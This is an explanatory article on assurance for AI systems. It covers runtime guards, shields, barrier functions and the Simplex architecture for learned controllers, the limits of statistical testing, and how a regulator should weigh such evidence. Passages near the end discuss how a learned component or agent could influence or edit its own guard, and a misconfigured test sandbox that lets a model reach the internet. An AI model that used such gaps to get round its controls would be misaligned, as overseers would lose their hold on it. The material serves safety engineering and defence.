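# What a regulator should accept as evidence that an AI constraint holds by construction

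## What does it mean to say that a constraint holds by construction?

A constraint is a condition that a system's outputs or behaviour must always meet. It holds by construction when the system's structure enforces it whatever the learned parts output, provided that certain stated assumptions are true. This matters for AI because a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the model does well on a set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, and nobody can reliably read them off a model with millions of parameters. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, therefore advise engineers to trust such components as little as possible and to surround them with simpler ones that people understand. Engineers had already dealt with bought-in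 software of uncertain origin in much the same way.

For example, a car might have a learned cruise controller that, many times a minute, reads the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them, and proposes an acceleration. Its developers trained it to give a smooth and economical ride. A guard, which is a short conventional program, checks each proposal before it reaches the pedals. (Engineers also call this a filter, a shield, a monitor or a safety cage.) If the proposed acceleration would make the gap to the car ahead too small, the guard overrides it and brakes. The developers then claim that the car cannot break the minimum gap, whatever the learned controller proposes. Their argument is an architectural guarantee because it infers the absence of violations from the structure of the system.

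### The claim written out

The full claim is that, for every input in a set X and under assumptions A, the output satisfies a specification φ. The specification is the constraint written exactly, here as an inequality about distances and speeds. X is the set of situations the claim covers, and A lists what must be true of the brakes, the sensors, the road and the other driver. "Cannot" is shorthand for this claim, so its meaning changes whenever X, A or φ changes.

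Two published proofs about car-following show how much can depend on A. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) uses cruise control as a worked example. Its theorem has the form "if the initial conditions hold, then after any number of rounds of control and motion the distance to the car ahead is still greater than zero", so it covers a trip of any length. In its model, the car ahead drives at constant speed. In the model used in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025), the car ahead can brake at any moment, up to a fixed maximum force. The following car can react late, within a stated limit, and the proof relies only on the weakest braking that its brakes are sure to deliver. Both theorems rule out a collision with the car ahead, but a manufacturer who relied on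 the first in motorway traffic would have no guarantee once that car braked.

The set of starting positions, X, also limits what the theorem covers. Prebet and colleagues exclude positions from which a crash is already unavoidable, since no controller could be safe there. This is reasonable, but such positions occur in real traffic. If a van cuts in two metres ahead at speed, the car is outside X and may hit the van without making the theorem false. If φ requires only a minimum gap to the car ahead, the theorem also doesn't cover the driver behind, who may hit the car when its guard brakes hard.

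### Four claims that are easily confused

A developer who says that a model "respects" a limit may mean any of four things. In the table, θ stands for the model's parameters, f<sub>θ</sub>(x) for the acceleration the model proposes in situation x, and g for the guard, which turns the proposal into the command the car carries out.

| Claim | What it amounts to | If the developer retrains the model |
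|---|---|---|
| The developer trained the model to respect the limit | Training favoured values of θ that broke φ less often or less badly | The new training supports the same weak claim |
| The model respected the limit in tests | f<sub>θ</sub>(x) satisfied φ in the situations x₁, …, xₙ that the testers ran | The testers have to start again |
| Someone proved after training that the model respects the limit | For every x in X, given A, f<sub>θ</sub>(x) satisfies φ, for this one θ | The proof no longer applies |
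| The structure enforces the limit | For every x in X and every θ, given A, g(x, f<sub>θ</sub>(x)) satisfies φ | The claim stands if the guard, X and A stay the same |

Training gives the weakest support. The usual method adds a penalty for violations to the score that training optimises. *CAffNet* (2026) says this encourages safe outputs, but *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) states that it does not guarantee the constraint is met. The penalty also competes with the developer's other goals, such as a smooth ride, so a model can finish training with a good overall score and still tend to follow too closely.

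Passing tests can fall far short of a proof. Prebet and colleagues trained a small neural network to drive behind another car, and it never crashed in simulations from 1,000 starting positions in which the car ahead braked hard. They then used a verification tool to search the whole input space for unsafe decisions, and it found 11,059 separate regions containing them. Simulations started from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with a hard-braking car ahead. The second claim in the table was therefore true of this network, but the third was false.

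An earlier network from the same work shows that the fourth claim can be true of a system whose model would break the limit on its own. The researchers had trained this network in a simulator where the car ahead seldom braked sharply. When the car ahead did brake sharply, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. They also tested the same network, with the same parameters, with two kinds of guard. One replaced an unsafe action with a fallback, and the other chose the safe action that the network ranked highest. There were no crashes with either guard. That is only a test result, but a separate proof extends the claim beyond those runs by showing that any action the guard's rule allows keeps the cars apart, under the assumptions about brakes and reaction times.

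The structure that enforces a limit can be part of the network itself. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) uses a final layer that moves any unsafe output into a safe region. Its formal requirement closely matches the fourth row of the table, in that the output must lie in the safe set for every permitted input and every setting of the learnable parameters. Chung and Kousik have to assume that each input has at least one safe output, just as the cruise controller example leaves out unavoidable crashes. They also warn that earlier networks meant to be safe by construction can still commit small violations, because they correct the output repeatedly and stop within some tolerance of the limit. For the cruise controller, φ should include any such tolerance, in metres.

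### The vocabulary of assurance

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification is the right one. Verifying the guard means showing that its program never lets through a command that breaks the written gap rule. Validating the rule means asking whether a car that obeys it is safe, for instance on a wet road or behind a lorry with a long overhang. Bloomfield and Rushby note that verification can in principle be perfectly accurate. Validation can't reach that standard because it compares the specification with what people need and with the world.

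An assumption is a condition on the sensors, surroundings, hardware or users without which the guarantee does not follow. One assumption behind the guard is that the car slows down when the guard commands it to brake. Prebet and colleagues found that even this failed in the simulator they had received for their study. The "brake" command only lowered a target speed, so a car travelling well below the target would still speed up. Their proofs did not apply to that configuration, and they had to train a new network that controlled acceleration directly. Bloomfield and Rushby consider identifying assumptions about the environment to be often the hardest and most fault-prone part of building a system.

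The operating domain, often called the operational design domain (ODD), is the set of conditions for which engineers design a system and authorities approve it, such as motorways in daylight without ice. According to guidance from the University of York, a developer should show that the vehicle is safe inside its domain, that it detects when the conditions no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state, for example by handing control back to the driver. The domain is described in ordinary words, whereas X and A are mathematical, and the two can fail to match. For example, "motorways without ice" may well include a wet downhill stretch where the brakes cannot deliver the force that the proof assumes.

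A guarantee's trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For the cruise controller, this includes the guard, the compiler that translates it into machine instructions, the chip that runs it and the tool that checked the proof. A proof about the guard's rule does not automatically cover the program in the car. For example, Prebet and colleagues tested a Python version of the fallback guard, without the verified translation to machine code that the full method provides.

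Even the proofs for seL4, an operating-system core that is among the best-known pieces of formally verified software, have a trusted base, meaning things they take for granted. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions, which include the correctness of the hardware, of about 340 lines of low-level code on one type of processor, and of about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The developers are much less worried about the proof checker than about these items, and they state that there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world. A short, explicit list is still a large gain, because reviewers can concentrate on it instead of on many thousands of lines of program.

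Residual risk is the risk that remains after the evidence has been accepted and the safety measures are in place. In the example, it includes the risk that a brake line bursts, the radar misses a motorcycle or someone got a rule wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby describe risk in the usual way, as the severity of a harm multiplied by its frequency, so even a very rare failure can leave a serious residual risk if it would kill people.

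An assurance level is a grade that sets how much rigour a component needs according to the harm its failure could do. Aviation uses design assurance levels (DAL, or IDAL for individual items) and the car industry uses automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL). Bloomfield and Rushby suggest, as a rough guide, that aviation levels C and D correspond to failure rates of about one in a million and one in a thousand, while catastrophic failures in airliners must stay near one in a billion flight hours. A guard makes these requirements easier to meet. If the guard alone keeps the gap safe, a few hundred lines of conventional code need the high grade and the learned controller can have a lower one. This advantage disappears if the guard relies on another learned component to perceive the road.

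A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It divides a top claim, such as "this car keeps a safe gap on motorways", into smaller claims about the guard, the brakes and the radar, until each rests on a test, a proof, an inspection or a record. An architectural guarantee usually supports one branch of the argument, and the other branches have to establish A.

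### What a regulator decides

A regulator certifying the cruise controller has to decide whether to rely on the developer's claim before accidents can show it to be false. Approval is meant to prevent those accidents, and the failures may be too rare to appear before thousands of cars are on the road. Approving the controller by mistake would endanger everyone who drives near those cars, but refusing it by mistake could also allow preventable crashes. In the simulations with a hard-braking car ahead, there were 996 crashes without the guard and none with it.

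The regulator decides mostly from documents, which the applicant has usually written. For instance, Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that United Nations rules for driverless vehicles were adopted in June 2026. Under these rules, the manufacturer has to demonstrate safety through a safety case. The applicant therefore chooses the situations in X, writes φ and lists the assumptions in A. Every situation removed from X and every assumption added to A makes the claim easier to prove but less useful on the road. For example, the proof is much shorter if the applicant assumes that the car ahead never brakes. A proof checker will accept the narrow claim as readily as the broad one.

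Regulators can also re-examine the claim after approval. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes how the draft of one of the UN texts tied the safety case to monitoring in service and required manufacturers to investigate safety-relevant occurrences and report them to the authorities. For the cruise controller, useful reports would include every time the brakes performed worse than the guard had assumed, whether or not anyone was hurt.

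## What does an architectural guarantee show, and what does it depend on?

An architectural guarantee lets a reviewer accept a constraint without understanding how the learned part works. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the benefit as strong assurance for the whole system from only weak assumptions about the AI inside it. The reviewer still has to trust the guard and everything around it, including the brakes and the wiring. How much there is to check depends on how the developer built the limit in. Some methods only restrict a model's numerical outputs. That isn't enough for the cruise controller, because the gap to the car ahead depends on what both cars do over several seconds.

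### Limits on the output

The simplest method is a clamp, which replaces any value outside a permitted range with the nearest value inside it. If the controller's permitted range is −4 to +3 m/s² (negative values mean braking), the clamp turns a proposed acceleration u into max(−4, min(3, u)), so a proposal of 9 becomes 3. Training can't undo this, because the clamp comes after the last learned parameter.

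Some limits apply to several outputs together. For example, steering and braking share a tyre's limited grip, so the safe combinations form a region. A projection moves an unsafe combination to the nearest point in that region. ShardNet's final layer does a similar job inside the network.

Other constraints concern how the output changes when an input changes. A developer may want to guarantee that, at the same speeds, a larger gap never makes the car brake harder. Engineers call such a network monotonic. One way to build it is to allow no negative weights (the numbers that multiply signals between layers) anywhere between the gap input and the output, and to use only units whose output never falls when their input rises. A larger gap then never lowers any later signal. The proof takes a few lines and covers every set of weights that meets the restriction. Monotonicity doesn't make the car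 safe, though, since a controller that applied full acceleration at every gap would also be monotonic.

A clamp has a similar weakness. An acceleration of 3 m/s² is harmless on an empty road and dangerous ten metres behind a lorry. To keep a safe gap to the vehicle ahead, the guard must include a rule for how much room the car needs at its current speed.

### How large the gap has to be

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, published such a rule as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), their mathematical model of careful driving. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. The smallest safe gap is

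d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c),

or zero if this comes out negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Speed of the following car | 30 m/s |
| w | Speed of the car ahead | 30 m/s |
| ρ | Time the following car takes to respond | 0.5 s |
| a | Its greatest acceleration during that time | 3 m/s² |
| b | The braking it is sure to deliver afterwards | 4 m/s² |
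| c | The hardest braking of the car ahead | 8 m/s² |

The formula comes from a worst case in which the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the following car keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes to a stop. A car that slows steadily from speed s at a rate r takes s/r seconds to stop, at an average speed of s/2, so it travels s²/(2r) metres. The car ahead therefore stops after w²/(2c) metres. The following car travels vρ + ½aρ² metres during the response time, reaching a speed of v + aρ, and then needs another (v + aρ)²/(2b) metres to stop. It stops short of the car ahead if the starting gap plus w²/(2c) is larger than its own total distance. Solving for the starting gap gives d.

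In the example, the following car travels 15.4 m before it responds and another 124 m while it brakes from 31.5 m/s. The car ahead stops in 56 m. The following car therefore needs a gap of about 83 m, or 2.8 seconds at its original speed, which is more than the two seconds many drivers learn to leave.

Comparing the two stopping points is enough only if the following car brakes less hard than the car ahead, as the proof assumes. Otherwise the cars can touch before either has stopped. Suppose there is no delay, the following car is doing 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², and the car ahead is doing 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The formula gives a gap of 6.25 m, but the following car gains 12.5 m before their speeds match. *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving* extends the model to cover such cases. Without that extension, a developer who fits better brakes and simply enters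 a larger b could leave the range in which the proof holds.

The formula covers only one emergency, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a required response to cover a whole trip. Once the gap is too small, the car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must stay stopped. Each emergency therefore ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents this result as a formal theorem for two cars travelling in the same direction. The argument fails if the car ahead reverses or brakes harder than c, so a wrong value for c makes the specification itself wrong.

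### Guards that use the rule

A shield removes unsafe actions before the learned controller chooses. Suppose the controller picks from five accelerations: −4, −2, 0, 1 and 3 m/s². For each one, the shield calculates the speeds and the gap one step later, assuming the car ahead brakes at c. It deletes the action if the new gap would be smaller than the new d, and the controller chooses from what remains. Full braking always remains if the gap was at least d to begin with. Without that property, the shield could delete every action. One of the guards that Prebet and colleagues tested was a shield of this kind, since it took the safe action that the network ranked highest.

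Shields can also operate during training. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that researchers have not settled how best to include them. A controller that has trained only behind a shield has no crashes in its training data, so it may keep proposing dangerous accelerations and rely on the shield to remove them.

A control barrier function lets the guard change the proposed action by as little as possible. It is a function h that is positive when there is room to spare and zero at the limit. For a stationary car s metres ahead, ignoring the response time, the room to spare is the distance minus the stopping distance:

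h = s − v²/(2b).

The guard permits only accelerations for which

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0.

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows with h. Far from the limit, α(h) is large and the spare room may shrink quickly. At the limit α(h) is zero, so h may not shrink at all and cannot become negative. At each step the guard solves a small optimisation problem:

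minimise (u − u₀)² subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where u₀ is the proposed acceleration and u, which must lie within the range the car can deliver, is the one it carries out.

This example has a simple solution. The rate dh/dt equals −v − vu/b, so if α(h) = kh, the inequality becomes u ≤ b(kh/v − 1). If v = 20 m/s, b = 4 m/s² and k = 0.5 per second, the car may accelerate at up to 1 m/s² with 50 m to spare. With 10 m to spare it must brake at 3 m/s² or harder, and with nothing to spare it must brake at the full 4 m/s². A smaller k makes the guard intervene earlier and more gently. The optimisation matters more when a machine has several controls, such as an aircraft's roll and pitch, because many commands may then satisfy the inequality.

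The choice of h also matters. If the developer set h to the plain distance s, dh/dt would be −v. The inequality would then not include the acceleration, so the guard could not enforce it.

The Simplex architecture passes the proposed action through unchanged until safety is at stake, then switches to a backup controller that is simple enough to verify. It also needs a monitor and switching logic. For the cruise controller, the monitor compares the gap with d, and the backup brakes at 4 m/s² or harder. If control returned to the learned part as soon as the gap was safe, the two controllers might alternate rapidly. Some designs therefore keep the backup in control until a separate condition holds, such as the gap exceeding d by ten metres. The term "run-time assurance" covers both these switches and guards based on barrier functions.

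The main example in Hobbs and colleagues is Auto GCAS, a system that stops F-16 fighter jets from flying into the ground. Uneven terrain rules out a simple formula, so the monitor repeatedly simulates the recovery manoeuvre and triggers it when the predicted path comes too close to the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

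ASTM International's standard F3269 covers how to bound the behaviour of drones that contain complex functions. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) treats a neural network as one of these functions and surrounds it with monitors that can switch to a safe alternative. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first version of the standard was based on the Simplex architecture, and the second allowed other kinds of guard.

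### Limits around a software agent

The same structure can limit an AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. The agent holds no passwords and opens no network connections of its own. It sends each request to a separate program, which checks it against a list of permissions and either carries it out or refuses. If the list only allows the agent to read one database, no text the model produces can delete a record, provided the agent has no other route to the database.

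The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory, already works in much this way. Outside users submit programs for its small robots over the internet. Hobbs and colleagues explain that verifying every program would take the operators far too long, so the laboratory treats each one as a black box and passes its commands through a barrier-function guard that prevents collisions.

Permission limits work only for rules that a program can check. Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that a monitor can check during a flight whether an aircraft is inside a fixed boundary, but cannot check whether an image classifier has correctly recognised a Persian cat. A program can check whether an agent's email goes to an approved address, but cannot reliably check whether the email is honest. An agent can therefore stay within its permissions and still do harm.

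### What a reviewer has to check

The argument covers only commands that pass through the guard. A car may have other routes to its engine and brakes, such as a parking assistant or a maintenance mode, and the reviewer needs a complete list of them. The list should also include any exceptions to the guard. Auto GCAS must stay inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The pilot can also switch it off. These are sensible rules for a fighter jet, but anyone claiming that the aircraft "cannot" hit the ground would have to state all of them.

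A safe action must also exist in every situation the claim covers. With several cars ahead, the guard can calculate an acceleration limit for each and apply the lowest, which satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a small change to the rules can leave no safe action. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at once, and the optimisation would have no solution. The developer should prove that a solution exists throughout X, and still provide a backup for when the program fails to find one.

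Developers need to measure timing on the real hardware. The response time ρ covers the whole delay from when the car ahead brakes to when the following car's brakes take hold. If the developer assumed a delay of 0.5 seconds but the real delay is 1 second, the required gap grows from 83 m to 111 m, and a guard that still keeps 83 m is 28 m short. Guards that simulate an escape path check it only at separate instants, and Hobbs and colleagues note that this does not strictly prove that the path is safe in between. Smaller time steps or an added margin can address this.

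The fallback must be safe too. Emergency braking protects the car ahead, but it may leave the braking car stationary in a motorway lane. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. A faulty navigation unit could have made the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the design includes checks for such failures. Some guards accept escape plans from an unverified backup controller. They simulate each plan before relying on it and keep the last one that passed, which the vehicle follows if the backup fails to find a new plan. For these guards, the reviewer must examine the simulation and the final safe state more closely than the backup controller.

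Finally, the learned part must have no means of changing the guard. It should not be able to write to the guard's memory or use so much computing time that the guard runs late, and an update to the model should leave the guard's program unchanged. Ancel (2024) describes NASA drone tests in which the safety functions ran independently of an unassured autopilot. A software agent that could edit its own list of permissions would have no architectural limit. Separating the two programs does not stop the learned part from influencing the guard through the guard's inputs, for instance if a neural network estimates the distance to the car ahead.

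Even when all these conditions hold, the quality of the learned controller still matters. Hobbs and colleagues say that a guard should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. Suppose a guard fails once in every 10,000 interventions. It would fail once in ten million hours if the controller needs one intervention per 1,000 hours, but once every 100 hours if the controller needs 100 interventions an hour. A developer who reports only that the guard works has left out how often the controller needs it to intervene.

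### Guards in flight

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a guard on a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in September 2024. For limits on altitude and position, the guard mixed the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The backup was a level 180-degree turn. The guard calculated λ from how close the aircraft would come to a limit if the backup took over immediately. Far from any limit, λ was almost zero, and at the edge of the safe region it would be 1 by design. Because the guard does not depend on where the first command comes from, a neural network could replace the pilot without any change to the proof.

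The team flew 14 test points over five flights, and the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then through a floor of 18,700 feet. In others the pilot flew at an invisible boundary and banked towards it while the guard steered away. One ten-minute test combined several limits, and the pilot tried repeatedly to break them. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits throughout.

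The limit on load factor, the force the pilot feels in multiples of gravity, held less exactly. For this limit, the guard kept every command between 0.2 and 4 g by clamping it, but the measured force went outside that range by fractions of a g. The designers had modelled the link between command and force as a simple delay, and the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way. Singletary and colleagues count every test point as a success, and a small overshoot may well have been harmless. However, if φ requires the force never to exceed 4 g, the flights violated φ. To fix this, Singletary and colleagues suggest a margin below the limit or a better model.

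The result is good evidence that a guard can withstand a hostile pilot, but 14 test points are too few to tell a regulator much about rare failures. The model also omitted wind and treated the aircraft as a single point with no angle between its nose and its direction of flight. Before approving such a guard, a regulator would need evidence that the margins cover what these simplifications leave out.

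Other demonstrations have used a faulty learned component on purpose, which directly tests whether the guarantee holds "whatever the learned parts output". *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a collision-avoidance demonstration with two aircraft, in which a neural network and a conventional backup each proposed an avoidance route. The guard predicted the aircraft's path under each plan, compared both with the intruder's predicted path and selected a plan. The scenarios included an intentionally defective network. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, also by Cofer, describes an earlier demonstration with an aircraft that steered itself on the ground, in which the guard kept the system safe despite defects in the learned component.

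"Demonstration" can refer to very different experiments. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), small drones stood in for spacecraft. In some runs, the neural controller and the guard received only simulated data, and the drones showed the result in a real room. In others, the controller or the guard received measurements of the drones' real motion. Only these runs exposed the software to real disturbances, so a reviewer should ask which kind an applicant used.

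### What guards cost

The F-16 flights also showed that a guard can reduce performance. When the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as control shifted between pilot and guard. The guard also intervened well above the floor, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the guard more authority near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control there. Similarly, the cruise controller's developers could make its guard smoother by letting it act earlier, but the car would then keep a longer gap and drive more slowly.

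These drawbacks can become safety problems if they lead people to disable the guard. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. To find out when a recovery would feel unnecessary, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they became uncomfortable. The designers concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to recover. An 83 m gap may cause similar trouble on a busy motorway, where other drivers can pull into it and make the car brake repeatedly.

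A guard also adds parts that can fail and gives attackers another target. Hobbs and colleagues advise engineers not to use one if a simple controller would meet the requirements. A regulator could fairly ask the cruise controller's developers whether a simple controller would be enough, since conventional programs can also keep a distance. The developers would have to show that the smoother and more economical ride justifies a learned controller and a guard.

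### When the built system differs from the design

The F-16's overshoot came from a simplified model of the aircraft. A system can also differ from its design because someone connected it wrongly. Suppose a company tests an AI model's cybersecurity skills. The testers tell the model that everything it encounters is simulated, and they rely on an isolated test environment to keep it away from outside systems. But someone has misconfigured the network, and the environment is connected to the internet.

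Isolation of this kind is an architectural guarantee because it should hold whatever the model does. If no connection leads out of the environment, nothing the model sends can leave. That reasoning is sound, but the environment the testers are using does have a connection out, so the guarantee provides no protection. An error like this can be more dangerous than having no guarantee, because people who trust a barrier may run riskier tests behind it.

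A simple check on the running system would find the fault, which a review of the design documents would miss because they show an isolated network. Before each test, an ordinary script inside the environment can try to reach an outside address that the testers control, and the test should start only if the attempt fails. The testers can also use a separate machine to watch for outgoing traffic, in case someone changes a setting during the test.

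The cruise controller needs an equivalent check. On a closed track, an inspector can replace the learned controller with a program that always demands full acceleration and drive towards a soft target at the speeds the claim covers. If the guard is missing from the path between controller and pedals, the car will hit the target. The inspector should use a production car with production settings, and repeat the check after any update that could change how the guard connects to the rest of the car.

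## How much can testing show about a constraint?

Driving a car at a soft target can show that the guard is missing. If the car stops in time, the test shows only that the guard worked once. To claim that the guard fails less than once in 10,000 interventions, the developer has to run many trials and infer a failure rate from them. There is a statistical limit to how low a rate these trials can support.

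### The 3/p rule

Suppose each trial has a chance p of failure and the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't affect the next. The chance of seeing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is 5% or less, a system with failure rate p would rarely have passed, and the tester may claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p. Setting

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). The top of this fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is almost exactly −p, so n ≈ 3/p. The guard would therefore need about 30,000 interventions without a failure. By the exact formula, the 14 successful test points of the F-16 guard support only a failure rate below 19%, and even that would require a random sample of flights. The test team chose the points deliberately.

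*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, testers would have to run them for 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles would be enough to test the injury rate.

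| Claim, at 95% confidence | Evidence needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| The guard fails less than once in 10,000 interventions | 30,000 interventions |
| Reported injuries are below the US rate of 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Deaths are below the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Failures are rarer than one in a billion hours, aviation's target for catastrophic failures | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |

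These totals are minimums because they assume a perfect record, and they establish only an upper limit on the death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate itself to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

### What driverless fleets have shown

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At its reported pace of more than 4 million miles a week, a fleet would cover RAND's 275 million miles in about 16 months, but the 8.8 billion miles would take about 42 years.

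The evidence on injuries is now strong. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, which works out to about three where human drivers would have had 58. An outside study found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

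The mileage doesn't settle the question for deaths alone, even though it almost equals RAND's figure. At the US average rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, and RAND's figure applies only if there are none. Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Its human benchmark also leaves out motorways, whereas RAND's rate covers all US roads. Most importantly for a regulator, the cars were already in service when they covered these miles. Kalra and Paddock asked whether test driving could establish safety before release, and their conclusion that it couldn't still holds for deaths.

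### Why testing alone can't support the strictest claims

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made the general argument in 1993, using commercial aircraft as their example. Strigini restated it in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers. An aircraft flies so few hours before certification that those flights add almost nothing to anyone's prior confidence that it will have fewer than one accident in a billion hours. Nearly all of that confidence must come from other evidence, which Littlewood and Strigini didn't consider strong enough either.

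A clean record proves little on its own. Suppose an evaluator starts with no view about the failure rate and treats every rate as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is only one half. A thousand clean hours therefore give even odds for the next thousand, and very little evidence about the next billion.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software, also in 1993. They rejected the idea of getting around the problem by building two programs and multiplying their failure rates. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours should fail together once in ten billion hours only if their failures are independent, and demonstrating independence at that level takes as much testing as demonstrating the combined rate. The cruise controller has the same problem, because heavy rain could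 make the learned controller propose a dangerous acceleration just when the brakes are weaker than its guard assumes.

### Counting earlier evidence

A regulator usually starts with some view of the car's safety, because the developer will have designed and checked it before testing it on roads. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) show how to count this earlier work as evidence without overstating it, using conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test, then updates these probabilities with the results. An evaluator can rarely justify a complete set of probabilities but may be able to defend one statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the developers met their target". The conservative method considers every set of probabilities that fits the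 statement and uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion.

In their worked case, the claim is that the car's death rate is below the human rate, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The developers' target, ε, is a hundred times lower. The evaluator is 90% confident that the car meets the target. The least favourable assumption puts this 90% exactly at the target and the other 10% just above p, because a car that barely misses the claim is the hardest bad car to detect. The odds in favour of the claim are then 9 to 1 before the test, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by about e<sup>n(p − ε)</sup>, so

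n = ln(19/9)/(p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of RAND's figure. If the evaluator starts with only 10% confidence, or odds of 1 to 9, the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

After one death, the same method requires far more driving, about 1.6 billion miles with 90% starting confidence. The least favourable assumption is now that the good car is almost perfect, with a death rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, which Zhao and colleagues treat as the lowest that tyres and other hardware allow. A death would be nearly impossible in such a car, so it is strong evidence that the car being tested is the bad one.

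Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the starting confidence on simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. The cruise controller's guard is one such subsystem. They would estimate the figure from the share of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that later proved free of faults. Regulators should examine that figure as closely as the mileage, since in this example it removes the need for more than 200 million miles of driving.

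### What the calculations assume

All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble real use. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) defines a model's failure rate by weighting each input by how often it occurs in operation. Suppose the cruise controller fails to keep the required gap once per million miles in dry weather and once per 10,000 miles in heavy rain. If heavy rain makes up 5% of real driving but 0.1% of the test, the test will understate the true rate more than fivefold. More miles with the same mix of weather wouldn't correct this. Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because the cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

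The system must also stay the same, and developers of learned systems update them often. Zhao and colleagues extend their worked case to a new software version. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, an evaluator who is 99% confident that the new version is no worse needs another 19 million miles. One who is 80% confident needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The evaluator had good independent reasons to trust the old version but has only this weaker comparison for the new one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that every software version needs some road testing.

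A guard can reduce this problem. If it catches nearly all the learned controller's errors, the failure rate of the whole car may stay roughly constant when the developers retrain the controller. Zhao and colleagues call this a first approximation, because a retrained controller makes different errors and the guard may handle some of them less well. They also consider a falling number of takeovers by human safety drivers useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety claims.

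Strigini accepts that the assumption of an unchanged car in an unchanged environment is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful because, if a developer's evidence is insufficient under ideal conditions, it is certainly insufficient under real ones.

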